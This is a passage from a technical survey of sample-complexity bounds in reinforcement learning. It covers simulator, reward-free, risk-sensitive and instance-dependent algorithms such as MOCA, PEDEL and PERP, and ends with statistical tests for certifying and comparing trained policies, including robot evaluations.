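
As δ goes to 0, the first term dominates, and it matches a lower bound that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove for finite horizons. An online agent needs (H⁴SA/ε²) log(1/δ) transitions in the worst case, so in this limit the simulator reduces the number of transitions needed by a factor of H.

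An earlier bound of (H⁴SA/ε²) log(SAH/δ) calls is smaller than the new one at ordinary values of δ. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when δ is below about 10⁻¹⁰. The best upper bounds therefore still give no reduction beyond logarithmic factors at the failure probabilities users choose.

Much of the theory of generative access concerns discounted rewards and transitions that stay the same at every step. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, takes the place of the horizon. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013) proved that estimating the optimal action-values requires at least on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) × log(SA/δ) calls to the generative model. The factor 1/(1 − γ)³ corresponds to H³ transitions, or H² episodes, which matches the step-independent rate above.

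Azar and colleagues also gave a matching upper bound, but only for small ε, and later work widened the range. For example, with γ = 0.99 and 10,000 states, values lie between 0 and 100, and the 2013 guarantee holds only for ε below 0.1, according to Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues. In this example, a variance-reduction method extended the range to ε ≤ 1, and a sharper analysis of the estimated-model method extended it to ε ≤ 10. An algorithm that randomly perturbs the rewards or the choice of actions then covered every ε up to 100. The analysis based on small worlds also covers every ε, without perturbation, but it matches the lower bound only for small δ.

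### One continuing trajectory

For average rewards, in the regimes described at the start, Wang's bound for learning from a single trajectory matches the bound for a simulator, which is of order SAD/ε², where D is the diameter. The earlier online algorithm of Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) has a bound of order SAD²/ε² steps, plus a start-up term of S²AD³. With 100 states, 10 actions, diameter 50 and ε = 0.01, the earlier bound is about 38 billion steps and Wang's is about 500 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

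The saving comes from requesting fewer samples from rarely visited states. Wang gives an example with two states and two identical actions in each, where the agent spends only a share p/(1 + p) of its time in the second state. For p = 0.01, if the agent requests equally many samples from both states, it takes about 50 steps per requested sample because it has to wait for the second state to come up. If it requests samples in proportion to how often it visits each state, it takes one step per sample. The two allocations are equally good by Wang's measure of coverage, which weights each state by how much time a policy can spend there in the long run. Rough estimates are enough for a rarely visited state because it has little effect on the average reward.

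The agent does not know these proportions in advance, so it makes a trial run with an artificial reward of 1/(c + 1) for an action it has taken c times, which steers it towards actions it has taken less often. It then collects fresh samples in the proportions the trial run achieved. If the resulting bounds on the gain are still more than ε apart, it starts again and tries other run lengths under a growing limit.

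### A reward function chosen later

The rates so far assume the agent learns a policy for one reward function. In reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent explores without seeing any rewards. The user then supplies a reward function, and the agent must produce an ε-optimal policy for it without collecting more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must be able to do this for all reward functions at once, including one that the user picks after studying the data.

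RF-Express, an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, explores well enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function within H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) + S is about 103, while log(1/δ) alone is about 3, so the bound is about 34 times as large as the one for a single reward function.

The extra factor of S arises because the agent's estimates must work for any reward function. For a single reward function, the agent averages one fixed function, V*, over the next states, and n samples give an error of order 1/√n however many states there are. In the reward-free problem, the rewards can fall on exactly those next states whose probabilities the agent overestimated. The error can then be of order √(S/n), so the agent needs S times as many samples for the same accuracy. Jin and colleagues proved a lower bound of H²S²A/ε²,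 so no algorithm can avoid this factor. Their bound is for transitions that do not change with the step, and Ménard and colleagues expect it to gain another factor of H when transitions can change.

RF-Express explores by giving each action an artificial bonus that shrinks like 1/n after n visits, while most algorithms use 1/√n. After 100 visits, the bonus is a hundredth of its original size rather than a tenth, so the agent turns to less familiar actions sooner. Like RF-UCRL, it stops once it can estimate every policy's value to within ε/2 whatever the rewards, and it outputs its estimated transition probabilities. The best policy under these estimates loses at most ε, because the estimates of its value and the optimal policy's value are each off by at most ε/2.

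Reward-free exploration is useful when the user cannot return to the environment or has many tasks. In the example, it uses about as many samples as 34 separate searches. If the user can list N candidate reward functions in advance, the known lower bound grows only with log N, so a guarantee that covers only those functions may need far fewer samples.

### Sensitivity to risk

A user may care about bad outcomes more than the expected total reward reflects. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study agents that maximise the entropic value

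(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the total reward of an episode. A negative β makes the agent avoid risk, a positive β makes it seek risk, and as β approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary expected reward. Suppose a policy earns 10 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its expected reward is 9.9, but for β = −1 its entropic value is only 4.6.

The lower bound uses the environments with one hidden better action, but with different probabilities. For negative β, the agent reaches the bad state with a probability of only about exp(−|β|H). This state still affects the entropic value, so the agent has to see it often enough to tell whether one action makes it rarer. For positive β, the good state is the rare one.

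Let G be the largest possible total reward in an episode, and let x = |β|G. For small ε, the lower bound is (eˣ − 1)²/(x²eˣ) times its value at β = 0. This factor is 1.09 for x = 1, about 5.9 for x = 5, 220 for x = 10 and 1.2 million for x = 20. Mild risk aversion therefore barely raises the bound, while strong risk aversion combined with a large total reward makes learning infeasible. For a given β, the factor depends on G rather than on the length of the episode. If a task gives a single reward of at most 1 at the end, G is 1 even if the episode has a thousand steps.

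Essakine and Vernade also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. The best earlier guarantee, even with a simulator, had a factor of exp(2|β|H) in place of exp(|β|G). When |β|H = 10, the earlier factor is at least 22,000 times as large.

### The best policy in a given class

With camera images as states, SA is too large for any of these rates to be useful, and engineers usually search within a class Π of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, asks what it costs to find a policy within ε of the best one in Π, when Π may not contain an optimal policy. Restricting the search does not necessarily make it cheap. For some classes, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

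min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² samples,

even with a simulator. In this formula, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and S counts a state separately at each step.

Three simple methods show that this is nearly the number of episodes needed. The agent can run each policy in Π about 1/ε² times and keep the best. It can ignore the class and learn an optimal policy for the whole environment, which takes about SA/ε² episodes. With rewards of up to 1 per step and S states at each of H steps, this becomes the benchmark H³SA/ε². It can also choose actions at random and estimate each policy's value from the episodes whose actions match that policy's. A given deterministic policy matches on average one random episode in A^H, so this takes about A^H log|Π|/ε² episodes. With 2 actions, A^H is about a million for 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for 100 steps.

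In supervised learning, the number of examples needed grows only with log|Π|, because each labelled example can be used to test every rule in the class Π, whereas an episode in reinforcement learning can be used to test only the policies that would have taken the same actions.

The bound is for the worst policy class, and many classes need fewer samples. With a simulator, a property of the class that Li calls its spanning capacity determines the number of samples. But Li constructs a class for which an online agent needs more samples than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. In small environments a simulator saves at most a modest power of H, but here a search can be feasible with a simulator and infeasible without one.

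The table lists the rates in the units theorists use. L stands for log(1/δ), and the entries omit constants and other logarithmic factors. Each episode contains H transitions.

| Access and goal | Unit | Enough | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, ε-optimal policy | Episode | H³SA L/ε² | H³SA L/ε² |
| Simulator, finite horizon | Call | H⁴SA L/ε², or H³SA L/ε² as δ → 0 | H³SA L/ε² |
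| Simulator, discounted rewards | Call | SA L/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA L/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Simulator, average reward | Call | SAD L/ε² | SAD L/ε² |
| One trajectory, average reward, high accuracy | Step | SAD L/ε² | SAD L/ε² |
| Online, any later reward function | Episode | H³SA(L + S)/ε² | H²SA(L + S)/ε² |
| Online, entropic value, small ε and large \|β\|G | Episode | HSA exp(\|β\|G) L/(β²ε²) | HSA exp(\|β\|G) L/(β²ε²) |
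| Online, best policy in Π, total reward at most 1 | Episode | min(A^H, \|Π\|, SA)/ε² | The same, for some classes Π |

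## Sample complexity that depends on the environment at hand

For the two-step example, the worst-case rate H³SA/ε² is 640,000 episodes at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the factor log(1/δ). The figure is the same for every environment with four states, two actions and horizon 2, however easy the environment is. Instance-dependent bounds replace the size of the environment with quantities that measure how hard that particular environment is.

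### Large gaps and rarely reached states

The number of samples needed to tell two actions apart is proportional to 1/gap². In Y, where the gap is 0.30, 1/gap² is about 11. In the hardest environments, where gaps are close to ε, 1/gap² is 10,000. For a bandit, the best algorithms need about log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/max(gap, ε)² over the arms. The best arm's gap in this sum is its lead over the runner-up.

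In an MDP, a wrong choice in a state lowers the expected return by at most the state's reachability W times the action gap. To keep that loss below ε, the agent needs only an action within ε/W of the best, which takes about W²/ε² visits to find. At W visits per episode, that is about W/ε² episodes. By this estimate, a state that is ten times harder to reach needs a tenth as many episodes.

The calculation covers one state, and losses in different states can add up. An agent that divided ε evenly among all states and steps would keep the total loss within ε, but the number of episodes would grow like S³.

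### MOCA: a bandit in every state

Wagenmaker and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called MOCA. Their measure of difficulty is

C(ε) = Σₕ min_π max_{s,a} 1/(wₕ^π(s, a) × max(Δ̃ₕ(s, a), ε/Wₕ(s))²) + H² |OPT(ε)|/ε².

Here wₕ^π(s, a) is the probability that an exploration policy π visits state s at step h and takes action a, and Wₕ(s) is the reachability of s. The effective gap Δ̃ₕ(s, a) is the action gap, except that a unique optimal action is assigned the gap of the second-best action. For each step, the formula uses the exploration policy that does best on the hardest state-action pair. OPT(ε) is the set of triples (s, a, h) for which Wₕ(s)Δ̃ₕ(s, a) ≤ 3ε.

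With probability at least 1 − δ, MOCA stops with an ε-optimal policy after about H² C(ε) log(1/δ) episodes, plus a term proportional to 1/ε. C(ε) never exceeds H³SA/ε², and the agent doesn't need to know its value.

BREA, the fixed-budget algorithm, borrows much of its design from MOCA. Both treat every state as a separate bandit, work backwards from the last step, and run a low-regret algorithm on an artificial reward to find policies that reach the states that must be sampled. MOCA has no fixed budget, so the agent keeps sampling and discards an action once its estimated return is clearly too low. Grouping states that are similarly easy to reach avoids the S³ growth.

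In the two-step example at ε = 0.01, the sum over steps is only about 3,000. The start state contributes 1/(0.5 × 0.05²) = 800, with exploration split evenly between a and b. The second step contributes 2,200, set by the hardest state-action pairs, those in X and Z, under the best exploration policy for that step, which takes b first in about 91% of episodes.

### The tolerance in state Z

These figures depend on how the tolerance in Z takes account of reachability. Kone and Jamieson, in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, summarise MOCA's leading term with the simpler tolerance max(gap, ε). In Z the gap and ε are both 0.01, so the tolerance is 0.01 and each action contributes

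1/(0.1 × 0.01²) = 100,000.

With the original tolerance, max(gap, ε/reachability), the value is max(0.01, 0.01/0.1) = 0.1, and each action contributes

1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000.

Both figures assume that every visit to Z goes to the action in question, so sharing the visits between two actions doubles them.

The difference is just as large in actual episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, finding the better action in Z takes 600,000 episodes, while finding one within 0.1 of the best takes 300 samples of each action, or 6,000 episodes. If the chosen action is still not the best, it loses at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per episode.

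MOCA's bound doesn't achieve this full reduction because of its OPT(ε) term. In Z, reachability times gap is 0.001, well below 3ε = 0.03, so both actions belong to OPT(ε). Each adds H²/ε² = 40,000, so C(0.01) is about 83,000 instead of 3,000. The extra term accounts for exploration after the eliminations, when several actions may remain in a state and the agent must still ensure that the policy it builds from them is ε-optimal. BREA's bound has the reach-scaled tolerance without this term, but it includes the square of the controllability coefficient.

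When ε is below about 0.00033, OPT(ε) is empty in this example, so MOCA identifies the optimal policy. As ε shrinks further, the measure stays at about 201,000, while the worst-case rate keeps growing as 1/ε².

### Why promising policies are not enough

BPI-UCRL and BPI-UCBVI explore by following the policy with the highest plausible value, which keeps their regret low. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that low-regret exploration cannot be optimal in every environment, so neither algorithm can be.

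The argument uses the environment from the opening section, where the best first action rarely leads to a second state and a worse action always leads there. Suppose the best action leads there with probability p = 0.001, and the action gap is 0.1 both in that state and in the state where the agent usually ends up. Ignoring constants and log(1/δ), an agent that takes the worse first action when it needs data from the second state can find the optimal policy after about 100 + 100 = 200 episodes. A low-regret algorithm needs about 100 + 100/0.001 = 100,100 episodes.

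A low-regret algorithm can't take the worse action often, because each time loses a fixed amount of reward, and its total loss over K episodes must be at most of order K^α for some α below 1. Nearly all its visits to the second state therefore come from the best action, at a rate of one per thousand episodes. This rate doesn't depend on how the agent analyses its data, so a better stopping or recommendation rule would not help. Algorithms that take only actions that may still be optimal have the same problem, because they stop taking the informative action once they know it is worse.

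When ε = 0.01, the agent can ignore a state that the best policy visits once in a thousand episodes, because a wrong choice there loses 0.0001 per episode. The example matters for exact identification or a very small ε.

In a second family of environments, with S states, S + 1 actions and horizon 2, a low-regret algorithm needs on the order of S log(1/δ)/ε episodes, while MOCA needs a number polynomial in S, so the difference depends on ε. With S = 20, S/ε is 20 million at ε = 10⁻⁶ but 200 at ε = 0.1, where this example is no reason to avoid optimistic exploration.

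### What optimistic exploration does achieve

Optimistic algorithms are simpler than MOCA, and their sample complexity also adapts to the environment. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, prove that BPI-UCRL stops, up to constants, logarithms and a smaller term that grows with S, within

H⁴ log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(p_min(s, a) × max(conditional return gap, ε)²) episodes,

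where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. The factor p_min is the smallest positive probability with which a deterministic policy visits the pair, where MOCA's measure has the probability under a well-chosen exploration policy. In the environment above, p_min for the second state is 0.001, and Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that optimistic algorithms cannot avoid this factor in general.

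The conditional return gap is at least as large as the action gap. Each deterministic policy that might visit a state-action pair has a largest shortfall from the optimal value among the states it might visit, and the pair's conditional return gap is the smallest of these shortfalls. In the two-step example, the worse action in X has an action gap of 0.10, but any policy that takes it has already lost 0.05 by taking action a first. Its conditional return gap is therefore 0.15, which reduces 1/gap² from 100 to 44. In Z, the gap remains 0.01, and each action contributes 100,000 at ε = 0.01.

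The proof assigns each episode a target, the pair with the largest confidence margin among those the policy might visit. The policy's shortfall is therefore at most 2H times the target's margin. A pair's margin shrinks like 1/√(p_min × n) after n episodes as the target. Once the margin is too small to be compatible with the gap, the pair cannot be the target again. This limits the number of episodes for which each pair can be the target, and since every episode has a target, the sum of these limits bounds τ.

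Tirinzoni and colleagues show why a regret bound for easy environments can't simply be converted into a stopping time. They construct an environment with many optimal actions, where an agent quickly starts to behave well. With a million states, 10 actions, horizon 21, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their theorem implies that the average regret falls to εδ within about 3.5 million episodes. Any PAC algorithm needs at least 100 million episodes on average in the same environment, because it also has to rule out better actions elsewhere. A user who knew the regret curve could stop early, but the curve is unknown in an unfamiliar environment. The same construction shows that the OPT(ε) term in MOCA's bound is unavoidable in some environments, even though it seems too large for Z.

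### Deterministic transitions

When transitions are deterministic and only the rewards are random, the amount of data a particular environment requires is nearly known. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* gives a lower bound on this amount and an algorithm, EPRL, whose sample complexity matches it up to a factor of H² and logarithmic factors as δ goes to 0.

Both use the deterministic return gap, which is V* minus the value of the best policy that passes through the pair. Suppose that b always led to Y in the two-step example, so that V* = 0.60, and that the actions in X were worth 0.400 and 0.401. The action gap in X would be 0.001, but no policy through X could come within 0.199 of V*, so the agent would need to establish only that X is bad. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², the expected number of visits to a pair must be at least

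σ² log(1/(4δ)) / (4 × max(return gap, ε)²),

with a slightly different gap when only one pair at a step is near-optimal.

The total number of required visits overstates the number of episodes needed, because one episode visits a pair at every step. Suppose the bound requires 150 visits to each first action, 100 to each action in X and 40 to each action in Y, which is 580 visits in total. The agent needs only 350 episodes: 200 that open with a, to make the 200 visits required in X, and 150 that open with b, which also provide more than the 80 visits required in Y. In larger environments, this calculation is a minimum-flow problem from network theory.

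EPRL discards an action once the highest plausible value of every remaining policy that uses it falls below the value some policy is sure to achieve. In odd-numbered episodes, the agent follows the policy that visits the largest number of under-sampled state-action pairs, even if that policy takes discarded actions. In even-numbered episodes, it follows the remaining policy whose value is most uncertain.

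In experiments on ten small random environments, EPRL needed several orders of magnitude fewer episodes than BPI-UCRL when ε was much smaller than the smallest gap, because it can identify the best policy long before estimating that policy's value to within ε. For large ε, BPI-UCRL needed fewer episodes, by a factor of at most 3. A version of EPRL that always follows the policy whose value is most uncertain did better than the full version in most of the environments, although its proved bound is weaker.

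### Judging whole policies

MOCA chooses an action in each state and then assembles a policy. PEDEL, the algorithm of Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, starts with a list Π of candidate policies and eliminates the bad ones. In a finite environment, its measure is

Σₕ min_ρ max_π Σ_{s,a} wₕ^π(s, a)² / (wₕ^ρ(s, a) × max(value gap of π, ε)²),

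where ρ is the exploration policy and π ranges over the candidates. If the best candidate is unique, its lead over the runner-up can replace ε. The fraction wₕ^π(s, a)²/wₕ^ρ(s, a) is large when ρ seldom goes where π goes, in which case the data say little about π. The number of episodes is this measure times H⁴(log|Π| + log(1/δ)), up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term.

PEDEL works in rounds and halves its tolerance each time. In each round, the agent collects data until its estimates for all remaining candidates are accurate enough, then drops those clearly worse than the best. The agent can't compute a good ρ directly because it doesn't know the transitions, so it runs a low-regret algorithm on an artificial reward that is high where more data would help most.

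Neither PEDEL's measure nor MOCA's is always smaller. For any ε below 1/2, Wagenmaker and Jamieson construct two environments with horizon 2 and at least log₂(1/ε) states. In one, PEDEL's measure is polynomial in S and log(1/δ) while MOCA's is at least of order 1/ε², and in the other the two are swapped. PEDEL's measure is smaller when every wrong policy loses a lot overall, even if some individual choices are nearly tied, whereas MOCA's is smaller when every wrong action has a large gap but the best policy rarely reaches the states where the choice matters, so some wrong policies lose very little.

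### Estimating only the differences

PEDEL estimates the value of each candidate separately. Bandit algorithms can do better by estimating only the differences in value between candidates. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this also works in MDPs.

In one example, two policies start with the same action, which usually leads to a common state and leads to two rare states with a combined probability of at most 3ε. The policies differ only in the rare states. PEDEL's measure is at least H/ε², which is 20,000 for ε = 0.01. Both policies reach the common state in most episodes, so estimating each one separately takes a lot of data from that state, even though they act identically and earn nothing there. A measure based only on the differences between the policies is at most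 15.

The true answer lies between the two. One policy acts correctly in the first rare state and the other in the second, so the differences between the policies are not enough to determine which is better. That also depends on how often each state comes up, which the agent has to learn from episodes that end in a rare state. Any PAC algorithm therefore needs at least (1/ε) log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes, or about 210 for δ = 0.05.

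Narang and colleagues' algorithm, PERP (Policy Elimination with Reference Policy), handles this by choosing one reference policy in each round and running it often enough to learn which states it visits. It then estimates how every other candidate differs from the reference. The leading part of its bound resembles PEDEL's, except that wₕ^π(s, a)² becomes the squared difference between the visit probabilities of π and the optimal policy. An additional term covers the reference policy and equals 3H/ε = 600 in the example, so the number of episodes grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

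The additional term would shrink towards zero with plenty of existing data from a policy in long use, such as a company's current marketing strategy. It is also unnecessary when the agent's actions do not affect which states come up, as in a contextual bandit, where each episode starts in a random state and ends after one action.

The table applies the three measures to the two-step example at ε = 0.01.

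| Algorithm | Step 1 | Step 2 | Additional term | Factor on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | 800 | 2,200 | 80,000, for near-optimal actions | H² = 4 |
| PEDEL | 10,400 | 11,500 | None | H⁴ = 16 |
| PERP | 1,600 | 4,500 | About 100, for the reference policy | H⁴ = 16 |

The factor H² also applies to MOCA's additional term. With these factors, the totals are about 330,000 for MOCA, 350,000 for PEDEL and 98,000 for PERP, still without logarithms or lower-order terms. PERP's measure is never larger than PEDEL's. Whether MOCA's or PEDEL's is larger depends on the environment, and here their totals are close.

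### Linear MDPs

Wagenmaker and Jamieson designed PEDEL for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities and mean rewards are linear functions of d known features. These MDPs can have infinitely many states. The measure uses a policy's average feature vector in place of its visit probabilities and is otherwise the same.

With d features and horizon H, any algorithm needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case, and PEDEL needs d²H⁶/ε², up to constants and logarithms. On one easy family with horizon 2, PEDEL's leading term is log(d/δ)/ε², while any low-regret algorithm needs at least d log(1/δ)/ε². With 100 features, these differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms. PEDEL's guarantee assumes that some policy can gather data in every direction of the feature space, and its lower-order term grows as the hardest direction becomes harder to explore.

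### Obstacles to using the bounds

PEDEL and PERP have to go through a list of policies, which must include all A^(SH) deterministic policies to be sure of containing an optimal one. The sample complexity depends only on the logarithm of this number, SH log A, so the data requirement stays reasonable, but the computation is infeasible except in tiny environments. MOCA and EPRL run in polynomial time, but EPRL's guarantee of near-optimality applies only to deterministic transitions. PIPS, the posterior-sampling algorithm, also avoids the list, but its guarantees cover only exact identification as δ goes to 0.

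The lower-order terms may not be small in practice. MOCA's lower-order term grows like log³(1/δ), while its leading term grows like log(1/δ). The cubed logarithm is 9 times as large as the logarithm at δ = 0.05 and about 190 times as large at δ = 10⁻⁶. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that a refinement reduces the growth to log(1/δ) log log(1/δ). PERP's lower-order term grows like 1/ε^(5/3) rather than 1/ε², a difference of only a factor of 4.6 at ε = 0.01, and an unspecified polynomial in S, A and H multiplies it. For a moderate ε, the lower-order term may well be most of the bound.

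Researchers have also not agreed on the right measure of difficulty for ε above 0 when transitions are random. For exact identification, the characteristic time 1/Γ is the right measure as δ goes to 0. For ε above 0, MOCA, PEDEL, PERP and BPI-UCRL each have their own measure, and no one has proved a lower bound that matches any of them in every environment. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect progress from combining exploration that covers the whole environment with a better elimination rule, but they note that without such a lower bound it is unclear which gaps and visit probabilities the measure should use. In 2026, Kone and Jamieson still listed the case of ε above 0 and tight bounds at moderate δ as open problems.

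## When an agent's training can be declared finished

Sample-complexity bounds describe how much experience training may take. When training ends, the user also wants to make a claim about the resulting policy. Four claims are common, and they need very different evidence.

| Statement | What the user needs | Environments where training may never end |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is within ε of optimal | A lower bound on its value and an upper bound on V* | None, if the environment is finite and episodic |
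| The policy is optimal | Data that exclude every environment in which it is not | Those with ties |
| The policy is worth at least μ₀ | A lower bound on its value | Those where V* equals μ₀ |
| The budget is spent | A count of episodes | None |

By itself, a spent budget supports no claim about quality, because in fixed-budget theory the error shrinks at a rate the user doesn't know.

### The missing upper bound

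Best policy identification aims to show that a policy's value is within ε of the optimal value V*, and the hard part is finding an upper bound on V*. BPI-UCRL and BPI-UCBVI compute this bound from counts of how often the agent has tried each action in each state. When states are camera images or text, the agent may never see the same state twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1 and the upper bound stays close to the largest reward the environment could give. Several of Li's lower bounds rely on this lack of repeated states.

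Neural networks generalise from one state to similar ones, but a bound on V* computed with a network is valid only under some assumption about the network. A common one is Bellman completeness, which means that if any value function the network can represent is used as the values at the next step, the network can also represent the values that backward induction gives for the current step. Steier notes that practitioners can rarely check this, and proposes a partial test for linear models. The test fits value functions to data from a random policy and measures how badly they violate the backward-induction equations on fresh data. If the violations grow with the horizon, the features are too poor. Passing the test doesn't prove completeness.

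Even finding a policy within ε of the best in a given class can take a number of episodes exponential in the horizon. For most large networks, then, nobody can justifiably claim that a policy is within ε of optimal, and the realistic choice is to stop training at a threshold or when a budget runs out.

### A policy that is good enough

In good policy identification, which Li and Cheung formulated, the agent must either return a policy worth at least the threshold μ₀ or report that none exists, with an error probability of at most δ. An algorithm for ε-optimal policies would solve the problem with ε = V* − μ₀, but the user doesn't know V*.

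Li and Cheung's algorithm, BEE-GPI, alternates between exploration and testing in phases. The allowed error probability for exploration is 1/3 in phase 1 and falls by a factor of three in each later phase. If exploration neither finds a candidate policy nor concludes that none qualifies within the phase's episode limit, the agent keeps its data and moves to the next phase, which has a higher limit. The agent reports that no policy qualifies only if the phase's allowed error probability is below δ/10, which for δ = 0.05 means phase 5 or later.

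The test of a candidate on fresh episodes also has a limit, and if the test reaches it without accepting the candidate, the agent goes back to exploring. In phase k, the test accepts a bad candidate with probability at most 1.65 δ/5ᵏ, and these bounds add up to less than δ/2 over all phases.

Suppose that in the two-step example μ₀ = 0.45, δ = 0.05, and the candidate is an optimal policy with value 0.55. If its average reward matches its value, the test fails in phase 1, where it needs about 4,200 episodes but is limited to about 1,250, and in phase 2, where it needs about 4,800 but is limited to about 3,200. It succeeds in phase 3 after about 5,500 episodes, for a total of roughly 9,900 test episodes. A single test with a fixed sample size would need about 150. BEE-GPI's test needs more because it checks after every episode, is repeated across phases, and allows for a total reward of up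 to H = 2, when the total here is at most 1.

When V* is above μ₀, the part of the sample complexity that depends on δ is of order H² log(1/δ)/(V* − μ₀)² for any S and A. The rest, which comes from exploration, grows with S²A and H⁴ but not with 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million therefore adds about 11 H²/(V* − μ₀)² to the sample complexity, ignoring constant factors, whether the environment has ten states or ten million.

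The total still depends on S and A. Li and Cheung prove that in some environments any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²SA/(V* − μ₀)² episodes, whatever δ is. Their upper bound also omits a large constant factor. The exploration rule guarantees only that the candidate's value exceeds μ₀ by about 1% of V* − μ₀, and a candidate with that margin would need 10,000 times as many test episodes as an optimal one. Most candidates should do better, since the rule compares μ₀ with a pessimistic estimate of their value.

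Certifying that no policy reaches μ₀ is much harder than certifying that one does, because the agent has to rule out every policy. In the worst case, this takes at least on the order of HSA log(1/δ)/(μ₀ − V*)² episodes.

For a policy worth 0.55 and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows how quickly the cost of a positive answer rises as the threshold approaches the policy's value. These are the sample sizes at δ = 0.05, if the average again matches the value:

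| Threshold μ₀ | Margin | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 600 |
| 0.54 | 0.01 | 15,000 |
| 0.549 | 0.001 | 1.5 million |
| 0.55 | 0 | No number is enough |

For the last row, Li and Cheung cite a 2019 theorem by Degenne and Koolen, which applies even with one state and one step. As with tied arms, an algorithm that must answer correctly on both sides of the threshold runs forever with probability at least 1 − 2δ when V* equals μ₀. A user can avoid this by accepting either answer when V* is within a small range around μ₀.

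Li and Cheung compared BEE-GPI with BPI-UCRL on two chains of four states, with H = 8 and δ = 0.001. They gave BPI-UCRL the exact value of V* − μ₀ as its ε, which no real user would have. BEE-GPI still needed far fewer episodes at all five thresholds from 1 to 3. All the thresholds were below V*, so the experiment did not test negative answers.

### Testing a frozen policy

The verification half of this design works for any policy, including a neural network whose training had no guarantee at all. The user freezes the policy, so that it no longer learns, and runs it for n new episodes. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average overstates the true value by more than 0.05 with probability at most exp(−2n × 0.05²). This is below 0.05 once

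n ≥ ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 599,

so 600 episodes suffice. If the average is 0.80, the user can say with 95% confidence that the policy is worth at least 0.75. The number of states, the number of actions and the size of the network do not enter the calculation.

Training usually leaves several saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, from which the user wants to pick the best. With 20 checkpoints, each test gets an error probability of 0.05/20, and the requirement becomes ln(400)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,200 episodes per checkpoint and 24,000 in total. All 20 lower bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, so the winner's bound holds even though the user picked that checkpoint after seeing the results. With about ten more episodes per checkpoint, the user can also say that the winner is within 0.1 of the best of the 20.

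Skipping this correction causes large errors when the tests are small. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 30 trials, the highest observed success rate will be about 67% on average. With 1,200 trials each, it will be about 53%.

A rollout test estimates the average reward of one policy under the test conditions. It gives no information about V*, as the two environments with the same reward for opening with action a showed. The exception is when the reward scale supplies an upper bound. For example, if an episode's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V* is at most 1. With 95% confidence, a policy that succeeds in 59 out of 59 fresh episodes then has a success rate above 95% and is within 0.05 of optimal, and establishing this takes no exploration. This does not help in the two-step example, because even the optimal policy earns only 0.55.

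### Comparing policies as the results come in

Rollouts take little effort in a simulator, but each trial on a real robot takes a person's time. According to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), roboticists usually summarise a policy by 20 to 30 trials. By the formula above, 30 trials give a lower bound about 0.22 below the observed success rate. Evaluators are therefore tempted to add a few trials whenever the result looks close, which breaks the error guarantee of an ordinary test, as repeated checking does during training.

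Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that evaluators can check after every pair of trials. The user chooses an error probability and a maximum number of trials, and the test spreads the error probability evenly over those trials. A computer works out in advance, for every possible pair of success counts, whether to continue or to declare one policy better. In simulations, STEP stayed within the chosen error probability, while a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials exceeded it when checked after every trial.

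One experiment compared two checkpoints from a single run in which a robot learned to fold a towel. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and the later one, after 70,000 more training steps, succeeded in 92% of 50. STEP and two other sequential tests would have detected the improvement after 17 to 23 trials per policy. But when two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of cases, none of the tests reached a decision after 100 trials per policy. A conventional test would need nearly 400 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Late in training, when successive checkpoints differ by a few percentage points, a robotics team will often be unable to tell whether more training is still helping.

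Many tasks allow partial credit, and a score carries more information than success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) extends sequential comparison to any bounded score with a test called N-SCORE, which uses the same kind of bet that justifies BPI-UCRL's confidence sets. A gambler starts with one unit and stakes a share ξ of the current fortune on the new policy. After each pair of trials, the fortune is multiplied by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy. If the new policy is no better, the expected fortune never grows, so the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore declare the new policy better as soon as the fortune reaches 20.

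If the new towel policy's true success rate is 92% and the old one's is 56%, the new policy alone succeeds in about 40% of pairs, and the old one alone in about 4.5%. A gambler who always stakes half their fortune will then typically pass 20 after about 23 pairs, close to the measured numbers. N-SCORE adjusts the stake as data arrive, and in its paper's evaluations it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

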